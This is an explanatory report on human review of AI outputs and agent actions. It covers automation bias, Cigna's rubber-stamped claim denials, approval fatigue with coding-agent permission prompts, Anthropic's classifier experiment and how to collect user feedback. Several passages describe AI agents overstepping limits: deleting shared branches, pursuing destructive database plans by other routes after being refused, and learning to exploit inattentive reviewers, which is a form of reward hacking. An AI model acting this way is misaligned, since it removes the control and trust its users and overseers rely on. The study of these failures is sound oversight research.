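Another result weakened on revision. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. They first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". According to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026), they reported in their August 2026 revision that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). They concluded that "no single support strategy is universally effective."

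Other evidence favours explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn technical explanations of another AI's predictions into stories. About nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing than the originals. The stories also tended to help people understand the AI's reasoning much better, without changing how often they agreed with the AI.

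In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down borrowers for being female or non-White, participants became more likely to override it. They could act on the explanation because it gave them a fact they could judge for themselves.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 meta-analysis that explanations made no significant difference, but their 2026 meta-analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. However, explanations that only made people defer to the AI would produce the same gain wherever the AI was better than they were, as it usually was in decision tasks. So the newer result is not evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

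An explanation on a review screen is more useful if the reviewer can check it. A handler can confirm or refute "The plumber's report, page 14, dates the leak to March" in a minute. If the assistant instead writes that it weighed all the circumstances and found the damage consistent with gradual deterioration, the handler has nothing to look up, and a wrong refusal may be harder to question.

### Whether judging first helps

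If seeing a suggestion sways reviewers, one remedy is to have them make their own decision first. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the case.

In an influential experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked online participants to replace ingredients in pictured meals with lower-carbohydrate ones, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Participants in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also tended to dislike the designs that most reduced these errors.

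In the German breast screening system from the previous section, radiologists also read each exam unaided before any alert appears. They found more cancers with the system than without AI.

Schlicker and colleagues tested the technique in their heart-sound trial. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Overall, the two groups did about equally well. But in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who had judged first did worse. They were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group.

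Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so they had not become worse at listening. They switched from right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. The recording and the picture had not changed, so the recommendation was the only new information.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the participants' loss of confidence. As the AI disagreed with them more often, their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. They had read that the system was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. Judging first gives people an answer of their own to defend, but it also shows them every disagreement with the AI, and people who doubt their own ability may respond by deferring to it.

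The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Buçinca and colleagues compared judging first with seeing a suggestion and an explanation together, and the explanation may itself raise deference. The heart-sound trial compared it with seeing a recommendation alone. Most people can reason about whether rice has more carbohydrates than spinach, but telling a murmur from a normal heartbeat on a recording is difficult, and the participants rated their own skill at it as middling. With 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block may also be partly due to chance.

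In the German system, the second opinion was more informative because the alert marked the place to look at again. With only the word "abnormal", a doctor wouldn't know what to re-examine. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they evidently didn't feel bound by them.

An insurer that wants its handlers to judge a case before seeing the assistant's verdict should also show them the evidence behind that verdict, such as the relevant document, when the two disagree. It could also send disagreements to a second handler instead of inviting the first to back down. Judging first takes more time, but it leaves a record of what handlers thought before the AI influenced them. By comparing first and final answers, the insurer can count how often its staff abandon a correct decision, which it could not learn from signatures alone. Schlicker and colleagues add that assessing cases independently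 may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

### Speed targets and the cost of disagreeing

The reviewers described so far have mostly been people in experiments, with no manager and no queue of cases. At work, agreeing with the machine is usually quicker than disagreeing. Suppose a handler at the insurer can sign a draft in two minutes but needs twenty to overrule one, because overruling means writing a new decision, recording a reason and getting a supervisor's approval.

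If the employer expects ten drafts an hour, a handler who overrules three of them has used the whole hour and misses the target the same day. Agreeing with a wrong refusal harms the customer, and it affects the insurer only if the customer complains, probably weeks later and to another department. The target therefore encourages staff to accept drafts even if nobody tells them to. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight.

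Blame can also discourage handlers from overruling the assistant. A handler who wrongly overrules it has made a personal mistake, while one who wrongly agrees with it has followed the system's advice, like everyone else.

People rely less on AI advice when accuracy matters to them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Hardly anyone declined when the advice was available. Participants with the advice gave correct answers about a third as often as those without it, but felt nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the advice less and declined more, though still far less often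 than people who had no AI.

People rewarded for something other than accuracy may avoid information that would lead them to disagree. In Chan's experiment, when participants' bonuses depended on loans being repaid, they wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations that might have shown them the discrimination. A handler whose bonus depends on keeping payouts low has a similar reason not to open the plumber's report.

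An employer can change these incentives without slowing everything down. It can allow separate time for overruling drafts, so that this work doesn't count against the target for signatures. It can let handlers pass a case to a colleague by saying that they don't know. It can also judge staff on whether their decisions were right, for instance by planting known errors among the drafts. Rewarding overrides themselves would be a mistake, since it would give handlers a reason to reject good drafts. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify their decisions in their own words, which should make it harder to approve drafts without checking them. But if only those who disagree have to write something, the requirement will discourage disagreement.

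### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. It describes how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, handled certain bills for tests and treatments that patients had already received.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system compared each procedure code with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered the procedure acceptable. If the two didn't match, it marked the claim for denial as not medically necessary. Many states require a doctor to review such a decision, and Cigna sent the denials to its medical directors, who are doctors, to sign.

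Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches, without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours, less than a month's work for one doctor. At twelve minutes each, it would have taken 60,000 hours, or about 180 doctors working full time for the two months. Much of the process's savings therefore depended on the doctors not reviewing the claims.

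One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a vitamin D test to find the cause of his persistent bone pain. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. A mismatch between two codes may mean that a test was unnecessary, or that the doctor had a good reason for it that the codes don't capture. That reason would normally be in the patient's notes, so a doctor's review could have been valuable only if the reviewer read them.

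Appeals were not much of a safeguard either. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial of one procedure it planned to add to the system.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company says PxDx is a simple sorting technology, not AI, and speeds up payments to doctors for common, low-cost procedures by checking that they submitted the right codes. It also says that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that doctors can appeal or resubmit a claim with corrected codes.

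Cigna has a point about the technology, since matching codes against a list is much simpler than what a language model does. The case shows what can happen to review when a machine makes the proposals and a person only has to sign them, but it isn't evidence about the accuracy of modern AI. A more capable system would still leave the doctors with 1.2 seconds. The patients had indeed received their care, but a denial could leave them with the bill.

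In May 2023, leaders of a US House committee asked Cigna for information about PxDx. That July, Cigna members brought a class action in a federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. Part of the dispute was about wording in health plans that required a medical director to make decisions about medical necessity. The judge did not accept, at that stage, that signing off the system's results met this requirement. California has meanwhile passed a law that allows only licensed clinicians to deny care on medical grounds, but this restriction does not by itself give them more than a second for each decision.

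Under the Dagstuhl framework, Cigna's doctors had the competence and formal authority to disagree. According to the former employees, the doctors lacked the evidence and time to do so, and the software made it easier to agree with 50 denials than to examine one.

### Who takes the blame

A signature also determines whom people hold responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, this person takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation and the company that built it.

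One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a light in the control room showed the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. Afterwards, much of the blame fell on operator error. The operators did make serious mistakes, but they were relying on instruments that other people had designed.

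A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 followed a similar pattern. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, decades after Bainbridge explained that people can't sustain that kind of attention.

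Rahwan argues that someone who will bear the consequences has a reason to prevent harm, but that reason is useful only if the person is able to prevent it. If the insurer gives a handler thirty seconds to read a refusal and then disciplines them for wrongly signing it, the next handler will be more anxious but no better informed. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for harm they lack the agency to prevent, and of overseers who become scapegoats for designers or organisations.

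Adding reviewers can dilute responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system for hiring, they found that with two designated overseers, each might leave the problem to the other.

IBM makes a related charge of "liability laundering". The term suggests intent, which Elish's argument doesn't require. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, because the operator is the most visible person when things go wrong. To launder liability, a company would have to put a person in the process largely so that it could point to that person later. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both leave a named employee, a signature and a company that says a human made the decision.

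It is easier to find out who controlled the conditions of the review. At the insurer, a manager chose how many minutes each handler gets, a designer decided which documents appear on the screen, and someone in finance set the bonus. If a handler had the full file, enough time and the freedom to decide, and still signed a careless refusal, it is fair to hold the handler responsible. Otherwise, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who set those conditions. The same applies between companies. A vendor might sell an assistant on the promise that two staff can clear 10,000 claims a month, while its contract requires the customer to check every output carefully. Two people cannot check that many claims carefully, so the vendor has passed on a duty that the customer cannot fulfil with the promised staffing.

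## Approving the actions of AI agents

The people described so far review finished outputs, such as a draft letter or a graded test, but someone who uses an AI agent has to review a task that is still under way. A coding agent asked to fix a bug may read dozens of files, edit some, install software and run the program to see whether the fix works. Checking the finished code is not enough, because some of these actions can do harm that leaves no trace in it, for example by deleting data or exposing a password.

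### How a permission prompt works

The language model inside an agent can only write requests to use tools, and ordinary software carries them out. Often the request is to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). With a permission prompt, the software shows the user the request and waits for them to approve or reject it before carrying it out. After a rejection, the model usually tries another way. Many products also let the user switch off further prompts for similar requests.

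Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each approval covered only one request, so a task with 40 file writes and 60 commands would produce 100 prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says each developer faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

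The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the prompt doesn't show. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a preview of an edit or a summary of a plan.

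Even a clear approval prompt may leave out information the user needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoice rows into that file. To refuse correctly, the user would have to remember or look up a step that the prompt doesn't mention.

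### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's usual evidence for it is that users approve nearly everything. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Most commands are probably safe, and if 3% were dangerous and users rejected only those, they would also approve 97%. Nobody can work out the catch rate from the 3% override rate without knowing how many commands were dangerous.

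Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act automatically.

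Even careful developers may approve an agent's actions without checking them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not help much. The sample came from social media and a paid survey site and doesn't represent developers in general, but the 61% figure compares two habits of the same people.

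### Anthropic's experiment

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions.

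The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. How often the two agreed can be calculated from the counts Anthropic published.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier did alone. Those six were about 5% of the commands the classifier missed.

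The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which would explain part of the drop, but approval fatigue would produce the same pattern.

It is less clear how far these numbers apply to developers at work. The testers were working on other people's code and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But the command should have been easier to catch because it was meant to be obviously dangerous and the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each tester saw only one such command, so the study can't show whether a few people were consistently vigilant or everyone's attention lapsed at times. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the results supported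 a change it wanted to make.

The experiment didn't include safe commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had separately tested an earlier version for wrongful blocking, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

The same earlier version did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so people do stop some dangerous actions in their own work.

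Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These sessions are closer to everyday use than the experiment, but users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag.

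The gap in the experiment is so wide that these doubts are unlikely to reverse it for a typical user who clicks through prompts, but they matter more for a careful reviewer. Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier article that for someone who checks every action, letting the classifier decide instead is "arguably a regression".

### What Anthropic changed

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

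In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without asking, since developers can see and undo such edits with version control. Riskier actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. It receives what the user wrote and the action the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive reason for a bad action could sway an AI model as well as a person. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

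In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A user who stopped to read the same request would know what they had meant by it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. The payoff rule supports this. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 hides a command that would cost $500 to fix. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of such commands saves an average of about 7 cents per prompt, which pays for six seconds of their time at $40 an hour. If the command could destroy data worth $500,000, the same check would save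 an average of $68 per prompt, enough to pay for an hour and forty minutes. A reviewer who took that long would presumably also catch more than 13.6%.

### The case against step-by-step approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that people are bad at making the same decision repeatedly, however much is at stake. He compares them to a new nurse in a hospital emergency room, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The nurse responds to every alarm at first, but responds more slowly after weeks of false ones. Nothing bad happens, and the slower response becomes normal until a real emergency comes. Brandwine said that people who approve an agent's actions also start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

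The Next Web presents Google as sharing this view. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, announced a move from human-in-the-loop defence to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans", but he was talking about cybersecurity, where speed is the main problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him explaining that attacks now unfold in seconds or minutes, which leaves people to set policies and monitor what happens. Volume is a problem too. According to TechRadar's *'An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans'*, one of Google's agents processed more than five million security alerts in a year, each of which would typically take a person 30 minutes. That is 2.5 million hours of work, enough to occupy more than 1,200 people full time for the year.

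Google is more cautious about letting AI change things. Google Cloud has written that fully autonomous fixing of security flaws "is not yet ready for prime time", because a bad fix could cause an outage, and that human-in-the-loop workflows "remain critical". In July 2026, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (deSouza, 2026) still called human management "essential". Google seems to think that AI can investigate alerts without waiting for a person, but should wait for one before making some changes to live systems.

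Companies can rely less on repeated approvals by limiting what an agent can do. Amazon bans some destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Such limits work as well on the hundredth action as on the first. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips all approval prompts.

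Users could also set some of these limits themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants, before a simulated day of work, set one standing rule for each category of consequence instead of answering the same question each time it came up.

But limits on access don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. If the hypothetical insurer lets an agent email customers, the agent can still email the wrong one. Brandwine describes agents that get stuck on a destructive plan, such as upgrading a database by deleting it and building it again. If such an agent lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do the same thing. He says results improve a great deal if the refusal includes a reason, for example that the action would disrupt a live service.

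Instead of having people approve every step, Amazon makes a named person answer for an agent's work from start to finish, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted "on behalf of Eric", and whoever deployed the agent is responsible if it causes an outage. That gives people a reason to think before they hand over a task. It is also fairer than blaming someone for one careless click among hundreds, if the person who deployed the agent could choose its permissions. If the employer chose them, that person may have no more control over the agent than the operators blamed for the Three Mile Island accident had over the plant. Naming a responsible person also doesn't stop a dangerous command that is already running.

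Automated checks can stop the command, but they have weaknesses too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites an outside benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own classifier.

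### Amazon's response to its March 2026 outages

Amazon has also reportedly added human review. Its retail website had several outages in early March 2026, including a six-hour one when shoppers couldn't check out. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The newspaper attributed the plan to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's technology.

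Amazon denies introducing that requirement. In a public correction, the company says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have.

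NDTV, citing *Business Insider*'s account of internal documents, describes a broader measure. For 90 days, any change to about 335 critical systems would need review by two people and would have to pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell also acknowledged in the note that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. The documents and Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI users could both be accurate if the two-reviewer rule covered all changes, whether or not they involved AI.

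There is less doubt about an earlier incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and announced that it had added "mandatory peer review for production access".

Peer review is consistent with Brandwine's objection, which is to asking one person for the same decision over and over. In peer review, a colleague who isn't waiting for the agent to finish reviews access or a change that could affect a live system. In the wiki incident, a person already stood between the AI and the website but followed the AI's advice. A second engineer who hadn't already seen the advice would have had a better chance of questioning it.

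Too much peer review can also tire people. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more code changes than others. Even if auto mode is only part of the reason, somebody has to review the extra changes.

The argument over the outages is also an example of how named responsibility can work in practice. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, criticised the company for putting more effort into defending the reputation of its AI tools than that of its engineers.

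### The case for redesigning review

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people approve agents' actions carelessly, but they blame how companies design agents. Users have to do their own work while overseeing the agent, and every prompt holds up the work. The information they need is scattered across the agent's plan, its tool requests and its earlier results, and it arrives faster than they can read it. Prompts appear when the agent needs permission, whether or not users are ready to judge the action.

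Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work themselves, and gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a bad step. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

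Anthropic's experiment supports the short-term part of this argument, since the testers' catch rate fell within a single session. There is less evidence of lasting harm, and much of it comes from research on other uses of AI, such as early work on the brain activity of people who write essays with a language model. Wu and colleagues also cite records of Claude Code use that only partly fit the argument. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from being in the loop, where they approved each step, to being on the loop, where they watched the work as a whole.

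Careless approvals could also affect future agents. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond, and an approval looks like a sign that the agent did well. If Anthropic had used its testers' clicks as training labels, 86% of the dangerous commands would have counted as good ones. An agent trained on such data would learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even more careless. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits reviewers' inattention, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

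Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened in any product. The first step is well supported, though, because approvals are clearly weak evidence that an action was safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, gives a similar warning about tools that learn a user's preferences. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not want the tool to make the same choice for them in future. Mitchell and colleagues would allow companies to train on approvals only after checking them against some independent measure of how well people were reviewing.

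Their remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions and to help them make each one well. Developers would set limits within which the agent can act alone, and let software check whatever needs no judgment. The agent would finish a unit of work and show all its changes together. Before a consequential action, the user might have to verify something specific or write down their own view. Employers would provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

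They also recommend that the overseer should not benefit from approving the action. That rules out the usual arrangement, in which a developer approves the commands of an agent doing the developer's own work. A company can have a colleague decide instead, as in Amazon's peer review, but a developer who works alone has no colleague to ask.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with people who expect better explanations and fuller logs to solve the problem, but argue that no interface can make up for hours of continuous approving. They also disagree with people who expect well-behaved agents to make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that training on people's preferences relies on the same tired reviewers.

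Anthropic's experiment is harder for Mitchell and colleagues to answer. They want automated checks to supplement human review, but in the experiment human review added almost nothing to what the automated check achieved alone. They would have to argue that the testers faced the kind of prompt that Mitchell and colleagues want to replace, and that people do better when the review is better designed.

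### Whether better-placed review works

Anthropic's figures show that users don't approve everything an agent shows them. Before starting a large task, Claude Code can present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. A task may involve a hundred commands but only one plan, which is written in ordinary language and is easy to change because the work hasn't started.

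But the 39% is also an override rate. Users may reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the request, or because reading the plan gave them a better idea. Neither reason shows that they would notice a dangerous step. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers stepped in when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. The first two are fairly easy to see in a plan. Plans may also need changing more often than commands do, and people who use plans may already be more careful.

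A good plan can also lead to a bad action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a project. Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The user would probably have approved a plan to "clean up old branches". To find out whether reviewing plans protects anyone, a company would have to plant dangerous steps in some plans and count how many users object.

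Hossain and colleagues ran a similar test with individual actions, asking 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt that gave a short description, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also included the exact details of the action, they approved 43%. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps reduced the figure to 32.5%. A fourth version presented the same facts, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Participants who saw this version approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

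The catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, mostly because people had more information. The last improvement, from arranging the information better, could be due to chance. Participants also became slightly more likely to reject safe requests, approving 92% of them with the first version and 86% with the fourth. They made only 12 decisions each, and every other request was unsafe, so they had little chance to develop approval fatigue. A company would probably see lower catch rates in daily use.

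The better prompts also took longer, with a median decision time of 33 seconds for the fourth version and 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt. At 100 prompts a day, that is about 55 minutes instead of 27. Few developers would put up with that, so a company that wants users to read such prompts would need limited permissions or an automated check to handle routine commands first.

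## Collecting feedback from users

A company that wants its AI product to learn from users needs a record of what they thought of its answers. It can collect explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a written correction. It can also infer implicit feedback from what users do, such as keeping an edit or asking the same question again. Users give implicit feedback constantly and explicit feedback rarely, but implicit feedback is often hard to interpret.

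### What a product can record

A rating takes one click and is easy to count, but a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong with the answer. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that answers hospital staff's questions about patients' records and lets them add a comment to a rating. One physician rejected a timeline of a patient's history as "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Another rejected a summary because it left out the patient's pacemaker and earlier stents. Without the comments, the hospital would have two identical thumbs-downs, although a false history and an incomplete summary need different fixes. A thumbs-up is just as vague, and users may give one to a convincing but wrong answer.

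A written correction can include the reason and the right answer. But it takes more effort to write, someone has to read and interpret it, and the user may be mistaken.

Some products show two answers and ask which is better. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, but a choice doesn't show whether either answer was good enough. Users may also be unable to tell which answer is better. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 paid online workers asked chatbots about topics they didn't know well, and in about half of the tasks they chose between two answers. Models predicted these choices from the text with only about 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. The researchers think this is because the answers seldom had errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice.

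When people edit text or code that an AI has written, the product can record their changes, which show exactly what they wanted to be different. The unedited parts are harder to interpret, because the user may have approved them or never read them. Someone who undoes an AI's edit probably disliked it, but may instead have changed their mind about the task.

A rephrased question suggests that the answer missed the point, though the user may only have realised that the question was unclear. An abandoned session is more ambiguous, since people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. *Bsmooth* (2016) deals with a similar problem in a data-search tool, where people who accept the default meaning of a search term may be satisfied or indifferent. It compares accepted defaults with people's explicit choices and finds an average bias of only 5% towards the default, so the accepted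 defaults were nearly as informative as the explicit choices. A company could run a similar check by asking a sample of users who left whether they had found what they needed.

Long conversations are not a reliable sign of success. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant that Google's developers use for coding. Conversations with negative remarks averaged about ten turns, compared with six for those with positive remarks. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes experiments in which a chatbot favoured messages likely to get a reply or prolong the conversation. Annotators preferred some of the resulting messages to the ordinary ones, but this approach also tended to make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly.

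Companies can also record behaviour that users hardly notice. When Chang and colleagues used mouse movements and eye tracking to help predict which answer people would choose, accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. People tended to read more of the answers they liked. The workers in the study had agreed to be tracked, but the researchers warn that companies might copy the method without asking for consent.

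### One complaint in three records

Suppose the hypothetical insurer adds a chat assistant, and a customer with a flooded kitchen asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe. The assistant replies that the policy excludes water damage. The customer writes "that is not what my policy says", opens the policy in the app and asks again in different words. The customer gets the same answer, leaves, and phones the insurer the next morning.

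| Feedback collected | What the record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs-down on the answer | Whether the customer found the answer wrong, unclear or just unwelcome |
| Written correction | "That is not what my policy says" | Which clause the customer means, and whether the customer has read it correctly |
| Behavioural log | The customer opened the policy, asked again, left and phoned the next day | What the customer disagreed with |

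The written sentence is the most useful of the three because someone can check the document it mentions. If the assistant then asked "Which part of your policy?", the customer might point to section 4, which covers burst pipes and excludes only slow leaks.

Even then, the insurer doesn't know who is right. The assistant may have misread section 4 or used last year's policy. The customer may have bought extra cover, so the answer was wrong for them but right for most others. Or the customer may have overlooked an exclusion, and training the assistant on the complaint would lead it to describe cover that doesn't exist. To find out, someone needs the assistant's full answer, the version of the policy it used and the customer's own policy. The insurer has to store these with the feedback, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

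### How many people give feedback

Researchers often repeat that only 1–3% of users rate answers. Chang and colleagues take this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *DRIFT* didn't measure it and cites only a 2024 blog post for it, by Nebuly, a company that helps businesses collect feedback. AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly*, which advertises a 2025 talk by Nebuly, puts the share at "less than 1%".

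Measured rates are also low, but they are percentages of answers or conversations, not of people. In Unell and colleagues' study, hospital staff rated 1.6% of their 74,729 interactions with the assistant. The 372 Google developers in Nam and colleagues' sample rated 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations included a rating. That 2% was about 120 conversations, so up to a third of the developers may have rated something during the nine weeks. When a vendor quotes a response rate, a buyer should ask what it is a percentage of.

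At the hospital's rate, the insurer would get 160 ratings on its 10,000 claim decisions each month. If customers were as likely to rate a wrong decision as a right one, they would rate only about six of the 400 wrong ones.

### Who is missing

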